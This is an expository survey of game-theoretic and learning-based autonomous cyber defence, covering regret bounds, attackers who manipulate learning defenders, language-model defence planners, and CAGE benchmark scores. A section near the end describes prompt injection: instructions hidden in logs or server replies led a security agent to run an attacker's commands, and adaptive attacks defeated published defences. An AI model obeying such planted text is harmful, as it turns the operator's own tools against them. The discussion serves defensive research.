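A selector needs a list of known attackers, whereas online learning needs only a list of policies and a record of how well each has done. The standard method is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. The defender gives each of its N policies a weight, starting at 1. In each round it picks policy i with a probability equal to that policy's share of the total weight. Afterwards it scores every policy with a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weights:

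wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(−η × lossᵢ).

The learning rate η sets how quickly the defender reacts. Regret is the defender's total expected loss minus the total loss of the single policy that turns out to have been best. If the defender plans for T rounds and sets η = √(8 ln N / T), its regret is at most

√((T/2) × ln N).

With four policies and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.105 and the bound is √(500 × 1.386), or about 26 units. The defender therefore loses on average at most about 0.026 more per round than if it had known the best policy from the start. If one policy loses 0.2 per round and the other three lose 0.5, the probability of choosing the better policy rises from 25% to 62% after 50 rounds and 89% after 100. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies and is about 55 units for 400.

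This is enough to protect the two-server defender without solving the game. After each night, the defender knows how much it would have lost by watching either server. If the most it can lose in a night is 5, the bound over 1,000 nights is about 93, or 0.09 a night. Whatever mixture of strikes the attacker used, always watching one of the two servers would have lost at most 1.875 a night, so the defender loses at most about 1.97 a night on average.

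In most networks, however, the defender learns only what happened under the policy it used, not whether a different response would have stopped the intruder sooner. The EXP3 algorithm handles this by estimating the missing losses. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives EXP3's regret bound as √(7TN ln N). For N = 4 policies and T = 1,000 rounds, that is about 197 units, more than seven times the bound for Hedge.

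### When the attacker reacts to the defence

Arora and colleagues object to regret as a measure. It compares the defender's loss with what another policy would have lost against the same attacks, but the attacker might have attacked differently if the defender had used that policy.

Suppose an intruder lies low after a quiet day, but does as much damage as it can after a day on which the defender wiped a machine, because it knows it has been detected. The defender's loss then depends on what the defender did yesterday as well as today.

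| | Watches today | Wipes a machine today |
|---|---|---|
| Watched yesterday | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wiped a machine yesterday | 0.9 | 0.8 |

On any given day, wiping loses 0.1 less than watching, so Hedge comes to wipe machines nearly every day and loses about 0.8 a day. Its regret is close to zero because watching on those same days, with the intruder already provoked, would have lost 0.9. But a defender that had watched from the beginning would have lost 0.3 a day, about 500 units less over 1,000 days. Ordinary regret does not include this difference. Théron warned about this kind of provocation.

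Arora and colleagues call the better measure policy regret:

(expected loss of the actions taken) − (loss from the best fixed action, with the attacker reacting to that action throughout).

They also prove that no learning algorithm can keep policy regret low against every attacker. Any algorithm has some response that it chooses first with a probability p greater than zero. An attacker could install a permanent backdoor if the defender's first move is that response, and do nothing otherwise. Over T rounds, the defender would lose about pT on average, while a defender that always used any other response would lose nothing. A defender that starts by choosing evenly among four responses would lose about 250 units on average over 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret would be zero, because after the first round every response does equally badly.

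The result is better for the defender if the attacker's reactions depend only on the defender's last few moves. Arora and colleagues show that the defender can then repeat each choice for a block of rounds and give the learning algorithm only the block's average loss. In the example, ten days of watching after a wipe average (0.9 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.36, and ten days of wiping after a quiet day average 0.74, so the defender can now see that watching is better.

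Their guarantee is useful only over a long run. With EXP3, two responses and an attacker that remembers one day, the bound on policy regret is 0.41 a day over 1,000 days and 0.09 a day over 100,000. Holding a response for a whole block also makes the defender predictable, and an attacker may be able to use the block to strike where the defender isn't looking.

### Revising a wrong model of the game

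An agent can also adapt by changing its model of the situation. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need with NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. NotPetya was built to destroy data, but researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations treated it as extortion, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

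In their method, Conjectural Online Learning, each player has a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models of the game. The conjecture may be misspecified, meaning that the true model is not among the possibilities. The hidden state of their one-sided game is the number of compromised servers, and at each step the defender either waits or takes a recovery action that resets the number to zero and interrupts service. One step of the defender's procedure runs as follows:

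1. The defender observes the latest alerts and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each candidate model.
2. It draws one model from this distribution and uses it to update its belief about the number of compromised servers.
3. It predicts the attacker's next moves by rollout, the simulation method described earlier, using a guess at how far ahead the attacker plans. It revises that guess by Bayes' rule as well.
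4. It runs a rollout of its own against the predicted attacker, takes the best action, and starts again at the next step.

The defender chooses its action as if the drawn model were true. Hammar and colleagues prove that, under that model, the rollout policy never does worse than the base policy it starts from. If the conjecture predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, the rollout policy's distance from the best response is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the base policy's distance. With γ = 0.95, this multiplier falls below 1 only when the defender looks at least 72 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with ℓ. Rollout may work well with a much shorter horizon, but this bound doesn't show that it does.

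The testbed experiment shows why a wrong model matters. The defender considered two models of the alerts that customers and attackers cause, and at step 50 the researchers changed the traffic to follow the second model instead of the first.

| Alert | Customer, before | Attacker, before | Customer, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
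| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium-priority alert triples the odds that the traffic comes from an attacker, but afterwards it divides those odds by three. A defender who kept the old model would block customers because of alerts that now make an attack less likely.

Bayesian revision can be slow when the defender has grown confident. If every observation in this example came from a customer, then after 50 steps of the old traffic the defender would typically need about 40 steps of the new traffic to favour the new model. Discounting old evidence would shorten the delay, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to shift the conjecture.

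Hammar and colleagues prove that if the game stays fixed, the conjectures concentrate on the models that best predict what the player observes. They measure the fit of a model by the average of

ln(probability of the observation under the true model / probability under the conjectured model),

which is zero for a perfect fit. In one simulation, every attempted compromise succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0 to 80%. Its conjecture settled on the best-fitting values available, although all of them were wrong.

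If play also settles, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. Each player responds as well as it can given its conjecture and its limited planning, and each conjecture is the best fit to the observations that this play generates. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' models need not be correct, so a defender can stay mistaken permanently. For example, a defender that always recovers its servers at the first alert never sees how a long intrusion develops, so it may never correct a wrong estimate of the damage one would do. Play may not settle, and the conjectures did not converge in a simulation where the number of customers changed at every step.

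Hammar and colleagues ran four of their five scenarios only in simulation, using alert data from a testbed with 64 servers. When the defender had two guesses about how far ahead the attacker planned, it found the right one after five steps. In the same scenario, the costs of a reinforcement learner oscillated as each side switched between best responses, while those of Conjectural Online Learning were much more stable. Conjectural Online Learning took 7 minutes to converge with two such guesses and 195 minutes with four guesses and 192 candidate models. Fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes, but the researchers caution that it solves a different problem and assumes that the players have correct models.

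The fifth scenario ran on the testbed and compared Conjectural Online Learning with two versions of Snort, one that blocked traffic causing high-priority alerts and one that blocked traffic causing medium-priority alerts. Conjectural Online Learning and the high-priority version blocked the least customer traffic, while Conjectural Online Learning and the medium-priority version blocked the most attack traffic. But the attacker attacked at every step regardless of the defence, and the defender's two candidate models were the same two that the researchers used to describe the traffic. The scenario therefore tested adaptation to a known alternative, but not to a model missing from the defender's list or to an attacker who adapts in return.

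### Adjusting a trained policy while it runs

Meta-learning prepares for adaptation during training. In the method that Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, the algorithm looks for starting weights θ that a short round of further training can improve quickly. For each practice task it computes

θ′ = θ − β∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on that task, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and β is the size of the step. It then changes θ to reduce the loss at θ′, after the step, instead of the loss at θ. In FlipIt, such a defender would begin as a compromise between the specialists and move towards the right one after a few games. In 2024 Tao Li, Quanyan Zhu and colleagues applied meta-learning to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and some of them may send poisoned updates. Like a pool of attackers, the practice tasks limit what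 the defender is ready for. A network defender may also get only one episode with an intruder, and the steps it spends on learning are steps in which the intruder does damage.

A defender can avoid further training by combining policies it already has. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, do this to change an agent's priorities during an attack. They adopted a modified CAGE 2 network from earlier research, which has three extra servers, for the database, the website and user log-ins. They then left these servers out of the score that the defender learned to maximise. The trained defender protected the operational server and neglected the other three. At run time the researchers mixed its action probabilities with those of a protective policy, which prefers actions that keep the three servers' data confidential,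 accurate or available:

π = (1 − α) × π(trained) + α × π(protective).

The adaptive defender sets α to 1 when it observes that the attacker has hit one of the three servers, and to 0 otherwise. When confidentiality was the priority, this reduced confidentiality losses to near zero within 20 steps. Availability was harder to protect because it depends on all three servers. A defender trained with an extra reward for protecting the servers chose protective actions on about 91% of steps in the 16-host network, but that share fell sharply in larger networks. The adaptive defender's share stayed at 51% to 52% in networks of 16 to 61 hosts.

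In the smallest network, a constant half-and-half mixture scored 51%, almost the same as the adaptive defender's 52%. The score undervalues the adaptive rule, which is meant to protect the servers only when they need it, but the comparison gives little reason to think that a simple switch makes good use of the defender's observations. The switch also comes a step late, because the rule responds only to damage that has already been observed. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that a better rule would act on early signs of a compromise.

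The switch also lets an attacker choose which policy it faces. While one of the three servers is down, the protective policy has full control, and it rates actions only by their effect on those servers. An attacker could keep disrupting the website to occupy the defender while moving towards the operational server. The scripted attackers in these experiments were not designed to try this.

### Steering a defender that learns

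An attacker can manipulate a learning defender without breaking into its software or faking any data. In the two-server game, a defender that commits to watching the first server a quarter of the time loses 0.75 a night to the thief, who gains 1.5. Suppose the defender instead uses Hedge, and each night the thief strikes the first server with a fixed probability of 40% and the second otherwise. The defender loses 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 a night by watching the first server and 5 × 0.4 = 2 by watching the second, so it gradually learns to watch the first almost every night. The thief then gains 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 a night. The defender's loss more than doubles because the thief now commits to a strategy and the defender responds to it.

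Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild assumptions a player facing any no-regret learner can earn nearly the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. In a zero-sum game this gives the attacker nothing beyond the equilibrium payoff, so learning is safe against the saboteur. In some other games where the learner has three or more options, an attacker can do even better than a Stackelberg leader. Hedge and EXP3 favour whichever option has the best running total, so an opponent who knows the totals can predict the next choice and influence later ones. For instance, it can let one option build up a long lead and then exploit the learner's use of that option until the lead is gone. Earlier research offered no efficient way to compute the best plan of this kind in general games, according to *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by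 anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024), but an attacker may not need the best one.

Deng and colleagues also prove that a learner with no swap regret limits its opponent to the Stackelberg payoff. A learner has no swap regret if, for each of its options, no other option would have done noticeably better over the rounds in which it chose that one. Such a learner cannot keep using a response that has stopped working just because it worked earlier. A known technique converts ordinary no-regret algorithms into no-swap-regret ones. The thief could still gain 3.6 a night against such a learner, because that is within the Stackelberg limit.

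An attacker can deceive a defender that learns its type by imitating another type. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study a defender that tries several mixed strategies, infers the attacker's payoffs from the responses and then commits to the best mixed strategy against those payoffs. They prove that an attacker can always do best by faking payoffs that make the defender adopt its maximin strategy. This is the most cautious strategy, and the defender could have computed it without learning anything about the attacker.

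In the two-server game, the thief would answer every trial mixture as the saboteur would. The defender would conclude that it faced a saboteur and watch the first server 5/8 of the time. A saboteur is indifferent between the servers at those odds, so the thief can strike the second without revealing that it is a thief. It gains 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 a night, against the 1.5 it would get by behaving honestly, and the defender loses 1.875. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to Stackelberg games in general and shows that a follower can always compute nearly optimal fake payoffs.

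Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a rule for using what it learns. Suppose the defender announces that if it concludes that the attacker is a saboteur, it will watch the first server 62% of the time instead of 62.5%. A real saboteur then strictly prefers to attack the first server. A thief pretending to be a saboteur must attack that server too, and gains 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 a night, which is less than it would gain by behaving as a thief. The change adds only 0.025 a night to the defender's loss against a real saboteur. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best rule when the defender has a list of possible attacker types, and a heuristic for when it has no such list. In randomly generated games, both did much better than ignoring the manipulation. The analysis assumes that an impersonator never stops pretending. A thief who stopped after the defender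 had settled on 62% would gain 3.72 a night until the defender noticed.

### Baiting a defender into overreacting

Attackers can also feed false evidence to the defender's sensors. In the earlier single-machine example, a sensor raised an alert in 80% of minutes on a compromised machine and 10% on a clean one, and three alerts in a row raised the defender's belief in a compromise from 1% to 84%. Suppose an attacker sends harmless traffic that makes clean machines raise alerts 40% of the time. The chance that a clean machine produces three alerts in three minutes rises from 0.1% to 6.4%, and a defender that has not noticed the change will wipe 64 times as many clean machines. If the defender learns the new rate, each alert only doubles the odds of a compromise, and three in a row raise its belief to 7.5%. It then stops wiping clean machines but reacts late to real intrusions.

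Kott and colleagues describe a related danger when agents learn from one another. An attacker who captures one agent could use it to teach the others false lessons. Their report suggests that a central command unit should compare information from several sources, checking the properties of the data as well as its values.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) combines three safeguards against overreaction. The system learns a graph of causes and effects from past records and uses it to limit the order of the agent's actions, so the agent must gather evidence before doing anything disruptive. Two policies then consider each case, one rewarded for stopping threats and a more conservative one that looks for harmless explanations. (Zhang and colleagues call the conservative policy the red team, although it does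 not play an attacker.) If the policies disagree too much, or if a score for the quality of the evidence and explanation is too low, the system hands the case to a human.

On CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless events as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. It still detected 96.1% of the attacks.

The formal guarantees are narrower. A check that can only veto disruptive actions cannot add false alarms, but this guarantee does not limit what a determined attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues also prove that manipulated data can raise the false-positive rate by no more than the total variation distance between the clean and manipulated data, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two. If an attacker could achieve a distance of 0.3, the bound would allow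 the rate to rise from 1.8% to 31.8%. The guarantee for the graph depends on how accurately the system has learned the graph, and Zhang and colleagues state that this guarantee does not prove safety.

The attackers in a recorded dataset also cannot respond to the safeguards. A live intruder who knew that ambiguous cases are handed to a person could create ambiguous evidence on purpose, because a person might take hours to act where the software takes seconds. The agent on the NATO group's vehicle might have nobody to hand the case to when the radio is jammed.

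## Language models as planners for defence

Most of the defenders described so far work with numbers, such as alert counts or a probability for each machine. Real evidence is mostly text: log entries, alert descriptions, security advisories and messages from staff. Somebody has to choose in advance which parts to turn into numbers, and the agent never sees the rest. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can read the logs directly. It also has general knowledge of how attacks unfold, so it can propose a response to an incident that no simulator covers. Zhu sees such models as the link between game theory's abstract strategies and the commands that carry them out.

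The earlier methods have strengths that a language model lacks. A solver can bound how far its strategy is from equilibrium, a few lines of code can sample actions with exactly the right probabilities, and a trained policy decides almost instantly. A language model's plan comes with no such bound and may take seconds or minutes to produce. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which tests models in head-to-head games, found gaps between how well they reason and how effectively they act under time pressure.

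### Choosing defences on an attack graph

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked four frontier models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to choose security controls within a budget. The seven attack graphs came from real kinds of incident, including ransomware and a compromised software supplier. A plan's risk is the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining route:

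risk = maximum over routes of (product of the success probabilities of the route's steps).

A solver computed the plan with the lowest risk, which is the defender's best Stackelberg commitment. The language models were given only high, medium and low ratings for each control, while the solver used numbers. The models' plans still came close to the optimum on the four simplest graphs, but there was a clear gap on the larger ones.

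The models were less reliable as judges. Malacaria and Zhang had them grade anonymous plans on a six-point scale. The correlation between a plan's risk and its grade was −0.87 on the smallest graph, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and only −0.27 on the largest. A deliberately poor plan averaged 1.76, but its average rose to 3.44 when the researchers labelled it "optimal defender". With that label, it outscored the true optimum in 26% of comparisons. This rose to 71% with a looser prompt that asked for numerical scores and did not mention risk reduction.

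The models did better when they wrote a solver than when they solved the problem themselves. On 36 random graphs, every program they wrote found the optimum whenever it finished. But on large graphs, the fastest program took about eight times as long as the purpose-built solver, and Gemini's ran out of time on seven. This suggests using the language model to set up the problem and ordinary software to solve it.

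### Why language models fail to randomise

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the matcher's prize for one of the two possible matches. As in the game against the thief, each side's equilibrium mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs, so the matcher should still choose each option half the time. When the raised prize was at its largest, the models chose that option 95% to 99.7% of the time. Human subjects in a 2001 experiment did so 96% of the time.

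Foster read a sample of replies and found 48, from three of the models, that computed the equilibrium mixture but still argued for a single action. In one, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

In a second test, which involved no strategy, the models were told to choose an option with a stated probability. Models that reasoned before answering chose the likelier option almost every time. A defender that did this with the two servers would watch the first server every night instead of with probability 5/8, and its loss against an adaptive attacker would rise from 1.875 to 3.

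Showing the models their earlier choices improved the averages but made the sequences predictable. When told to choose evenly, five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Suppose a defender watches one of two servers each night, and an attack on an unwatched server causes a loss of 5 or 3, depending on the server. If the defender watches each server half the time but switches on 90% of nights, an attacker who strikes whichever server the defender watched last night causes an average loss of 0.9 × (5 + 3)/2 = 3.6. Choosing by independent coin tosses would limit the average loss to 2.5.

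In the second test, a random-number tool cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what exact sampling would produce. In the game, however, the models decided whether to use the tool. Google's Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric and in 7% when they were not. An opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no reliable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

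The wording of a game also affects how models reason about it. When *Failure to Mix* (2025) presented nearly the same game as a story about a start-up's chief executive facing a dominant rival, models became far less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution. Incident reports also describe events as a narrative, so a model's skill in abstract games may not carry over to a real intrusion.

Training can make language models better at planning defence. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, studied where to place honeypots when machines keep leaving a network, since each departure changes the game. They trained six open models on a solver's answers and tested them on 1,524 departures. Every untrained model, including four proprietary ones, was easier to exploit than a defender that spread its honeypots evenly. The untrained models also ignored whether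 the departing machine lay on an attack path. After training, open models of modest size beat every untrained one, although invalid answers still lowered their results.

### Reasoning about an opponent

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models reason about an opponent in Leduc hold'em. More than 47% of the planning steps rested on unsupported assumptions, such as a guess about the opponent's hand that the model dropped a step later without new evidence. In one situation, the model's estimate of the probability that the opponent would make a particular move ranged from 10% to 90%. Irrelevant past games also changed the model's choices.

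SAGE adds an equilibrium strategy to the prompt as a starting point, along with a running estimate of the opponent's style and notes on what the model overlooked in similar past situations. The table gives average winnings per game against six styles of opponent.

| Player | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| With the equilibrium strategy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
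| With the opponent estimate | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Full SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |
| Equilibrium-style program, no language model | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |

The equilibrium strategy and the opponent estimate each helped in two of the three games, and combining both with the notes gave the best results in all three. But in direct play at Leduc hold'em, full SAGE lost almost 3 points per game to the same language model with only the equilibrium strategy. Each pairing lasted just 60 games, but a loss that size fits the trade-off between exploiting weak opponents and staying safe against strong ones.

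### Turning the agent's logs into a game

Leduc hold'em is small enough for a computer to find an equilibrium in advance, whereas nobody can write out the full game for a live network. Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR), which Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity AI*, builds a much smaller game from the agent's own record of what it has found. The agent, called CAI, is a language model that runs security tools. The method repeats four steps after every five interactions, or about 80 tool calls:

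1. A language model reads the log and draws an attack graph of 4 to 25 nodes. Ordinary code then removes loops and connects stray starting points.
2. The method scores each step by how close the next vulnerability is in the log, measured in messages, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and cost. If the log has 101 messages and the vulnerability lies 11 messages on, the message score is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. If the step used 5% of the tokens and 5% of the cost, those scores are 0.95. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 0.935.
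3. A solver finds the equilibrium of a game in which the attacker moves along the graph while the defender chooses which nodes to inspect. This takes under five milliseconds. In one example, the defender should make 67% of its inspections at one node and 33% at another, which holds the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%.
4. A digest of the result goes into the agent's instructions. Either fixed rules or a language model writes it.

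The scores replace the success probabilities of the original Cut-the-Rope game. They partly measure how much the agent wrote, so an agent that writes at length before reaching an easy exploit makes that exploit look hard. The digest also turns probabilities into advice, and nothing in the method makes the agent choose its inspections at random. Foster's results suggest that a language model would choose the 67% node nearly every time.

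Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first tested G-CTR by attacking a server with an old flaw called Shellshock. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without guidance, 3 of 15 with the rule-based digest and 6 of 14 with the digest that a language model wrote. The paper's abstract gives a rise from 20.0% to 42.9%, which compares the two digests; the unguided agent's success rate was 13.3%. With so few runs, a gap in favour of guidance as large as that between the unguided agent and the language-model digest would arise by chance about 9% of the time if guidance had no effect.

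This ablation, a test that removes or swaps one part of a system, gives little evidence that the game theory helped. Both digests used the same equilibrium analysis, but the rule-based one added only one success. Most of the gain came from having a language model write the digest. The researchers did not test a language model that summarised the log without the equilibrium analysis, so a good summary alone might have worked as well.

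They then ran contests in which each team attacked the other's machine and defended its own. The table gives each guided team's wins and losses against an unguided team using the same language model. The remaining matches were ties.

| Who receives the guidance | Cowsay (wins, losses) | Pingpong (wins, losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33%, 43% | 19%, 24% |
| Defender only | 57%, 29% | 25%, 15% |
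| Both, with separate graphs | 53%, 24% | 14%, 32% |
| Both, with one shared graph and context | 38%, 33% | 52%, 29% |

Guiding only the defender helped in both contests, but guiding only the attacker helped in neither. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker became fixed on routes that no longer worked. The paper's headline result, roughly two wins for every loss, comes from the shared-graph team in pingpong. In cowsay, that team was almost level with the unguided one. The shared-graph team beat the team with separate graphs in both contests, but its two agents also shared everything they had seen, which may have helped more than the equilibrium did.

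Both contests were in the "very easy" category. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which builds CAI and the language model that ran it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Simulating the recovery before acting

Gao, Hammar and Li, in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026, use a language model as its own simulator. They first trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples from past incidents. The model summarises a recovery in six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, evicted the intruder, hardened the system and restored service. The agent then plans as follows:

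1. It estimates the six answers from the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics.
2. It proposes three actions and predicts the recovery state and the alerts that would follow each one.
3. It simulates three complete recoveries for each action and takes the action with the shortest average. An action that would achieve nothing leaves all six answers unchanged, so its simulated recoveries take longer and the agent discards it.
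4. It compares the real alerts with the predicted ones. If they differ significantly, it asks a larger model, GPT-5.2, for a better guess at the tactics and plans again.

This is rollout with a revisable conjecture, as in Conjectural Online Learning, but with a language model in place of the mathematical model. The same language model makes the proposal and checks it, so a mistake in its knowledge can affect both. It estimated all six answers correctly in 98% of test cases. Its alert predictions, which step 4 relies on, were weaker. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and spurious predictions, were 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common types of attack and 0.57 for normal activity.

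On recorded incidents from four datasets, the agent's average recovery time was 10.3 units. This was 23% faster than an earlier specialised system of the same size, which took 13.46, and 36% to 40% faster than three general-purpose models from 2025, which took between 16.2 and 17.3. The abstract reports recovery up to 23% faster than frontier models, but that figure matches the comparison with the specialised system.

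Each action adds 1 to the total, an action that GPT-5.2 labels superfluous adds 1 more, and a failed recovery adds 20, so the total is not in minutes. GPT-5.2 therefore helped to steer the agent and also graded it. The incidents were recordings, so the attackers could not adapt to the plan.

The ablation is clearer than the one for G-CTR. Removing the lookahead simulation raised the average from 10.3 to 16.2 units, so planning accounts for a large part of the result. Removing the specialised training raised it to 20.9, and removing the revision of tactics to 12.6. Gao and colleagues suspect that revision mattered less because most test cases needed only about five actions. Producing a plan of that length took an average of 20 minutes on one graphics processor, which is long enough for many intruders to finish their attack.

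### Advising a defender during training

A defender can also use a language model during training and then run without it. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes the CybORG network to a language model in words, matches the reply to an available action and uses this advice to train small defenders.

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) turns a language model's advice into rewards. During training, the system periodically shows the model recent moments when the intruder had just spread to a new machine. The model recommends a response for each machine, such as analysing or restoring it. The learner receives a bonus of at most 0.01 when it makes a recommended choice in such a situation. It always picks its own actions, so a bad recommendation can do only limited harm.

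After training in CAGE 2, the defender scored −17.9 against B_line, compared with −21.5 for the same learner without advice. Against Meander, it scored −28.6, compared with −30.4 without advice. The advantage was larger early in training. Martinez and colleagues' method also outperformed several versions of potential-based shaping. The language model's own contribution is unknown because they did not test the bonuses without it, and some bonuses came from fixed rules, including a full bonus for restoring any newly compromised machine that the model's latest reply left out.

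A language model can also write the whole reward table. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 revise the rewards of a defender that places decoys on a 15-machine network. The experts' table gave a 20-point penalty for each decoy. Asked for a more proactive defender, the model changed this to a 20-point reward. The new defender placed many more decoys but protected the network less well. In 95% of episodes the attacker needed more than 11 steps to do damage, compared with more than 15 under the experts' table. After a more careful request, the model set a 5-point penalty.

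The researchers also asked for "aggressive" and "stealthy" attackers, and the second proactive defender did best against both. It held off the aggressive attacker for 15 steps and the stealthy one for 18, compared with 10 and 13 for the defender with the experts' table. But these attackers differed only in the rewards used to train the defender, and all followed the same script. The experiment therefore compares nine sets of rewards against the same attacker behaviour, and does not support Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that a defender should switch policies according to the attacker it meets.

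### Reading text that the attacker can write

Logs contain file names, web requests and account names, many of which an attacker can choose, so a defence agent that reads logs also reads text written by the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in such text and the language model follows them as if they came from its operator. These instructions might tell the agent to ignore a machine or run a command.

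In 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and Per Mannermaa Rynning showed that a malicious server could plant instructions in its replies and get CAI, the agent behind G-CTR, to run commands for the server's owner. This weakness is common to agents that use tools. In AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text.

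Such figures, like a score against B_line, can overstate how well a defence works because the attacker does not adapt to it. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

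Limiting what a successful injection can do is safer than trying to recognise every injection. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one language model writes the plan from the user's request alone, while a second reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. A defence agent is harder to protect this way because the right response depends on what the logs contain.

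Separating data from instructions also does nothing against false information. Without injecting any commands, an intruder can write log entries that make a saboteur look like a thief. Malacaria and Zhang's label, a single false description, nearly doubled a poor plan's score. In G-CTR, invented findings could add false routes to the attack graph, and the solver would then correctly compute an equilibrium for a game based on that false graph.

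A partial answer is to let the language model adjust a strategy but not choose it. Suppose ordinary software computes the equilibrium for the two servers, lets the model move the probability of watching the first by at most 0.1 either way, and draws the random number itself. Whatever the logs contain, that probability stays between 0.525 and 0.725, and the expected loss cannot exceed 5 × 0.475 = 2.375. If the model could choose freely, an attacker could manipulate it into watching the second server every night and then cause a loss of 5 by striking the first. The limit holds only if the servers' values come from a source the attacker cannot modify.

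## How well trained defenders hold up in tests and in use

Few of the defenders described so far come with a guarantee like that one. The evidence for them is test scores, many from the CAGE challenges, which are public contests on the CybORG simulator. Teams submitted 18 defenders to the second challenge, CAGE 2, and the organisers could evaluate 16. The organisers used the B_line and Meander attackers, as well as Sleep, an attacker that does nothing, to check whether a defender could tell when there was no threat. They concluded in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* that deep reinforcement learning was a suitable candidate for autonomous cyber defence.

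In the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, five defending agents share one network and one score over episodes of 500 steps. The team loses points when its simulated users lose work or cannot reach services, and when the attacker completes a strike. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. The two best entries scored −113.81 and −118.46, and KEEP, which Potteiger and colleagues also attacked in CAGE 2, came fifth of 14 with −193.68. None of the four teams above KEEP released its code or its trained agent, so researchers mostly compare new methods with KEEP and with H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender that scored −129.53 after the contest.

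Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology audited these scores in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026). They reran both released defenders and got −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert. The published scores are therefore reproducible, but comparisons based on them are less reliable.

### Noise, charges and ignored orders

KEEP chooses its actions at random, using probabilities from its neural network. The contest's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up each scenario, but not KEEP's own draws. The auditors replayed the same 100 scenarios with fresh draws and found that the draws accounted for 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores, and differences between the scenarios accounted for the rest. One episode's score has a standard deviation of about 63 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two identical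 copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points. The contest's two best entries finished 4.65 points apart, and if both are as noisy as KEEP, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points.

KEEP also does better when it draws its actions at random from its policy than when it always takes the most probable one, scoring −187 instead of −552. The attacker in this test is a script that cannot exploit a predictable defender, so the usual reason for using a mixed strategy against an intelligent opponent does not apply. One possible explanation is that a defender with no randomness keeps repeating a useless action while its observations stay the same.

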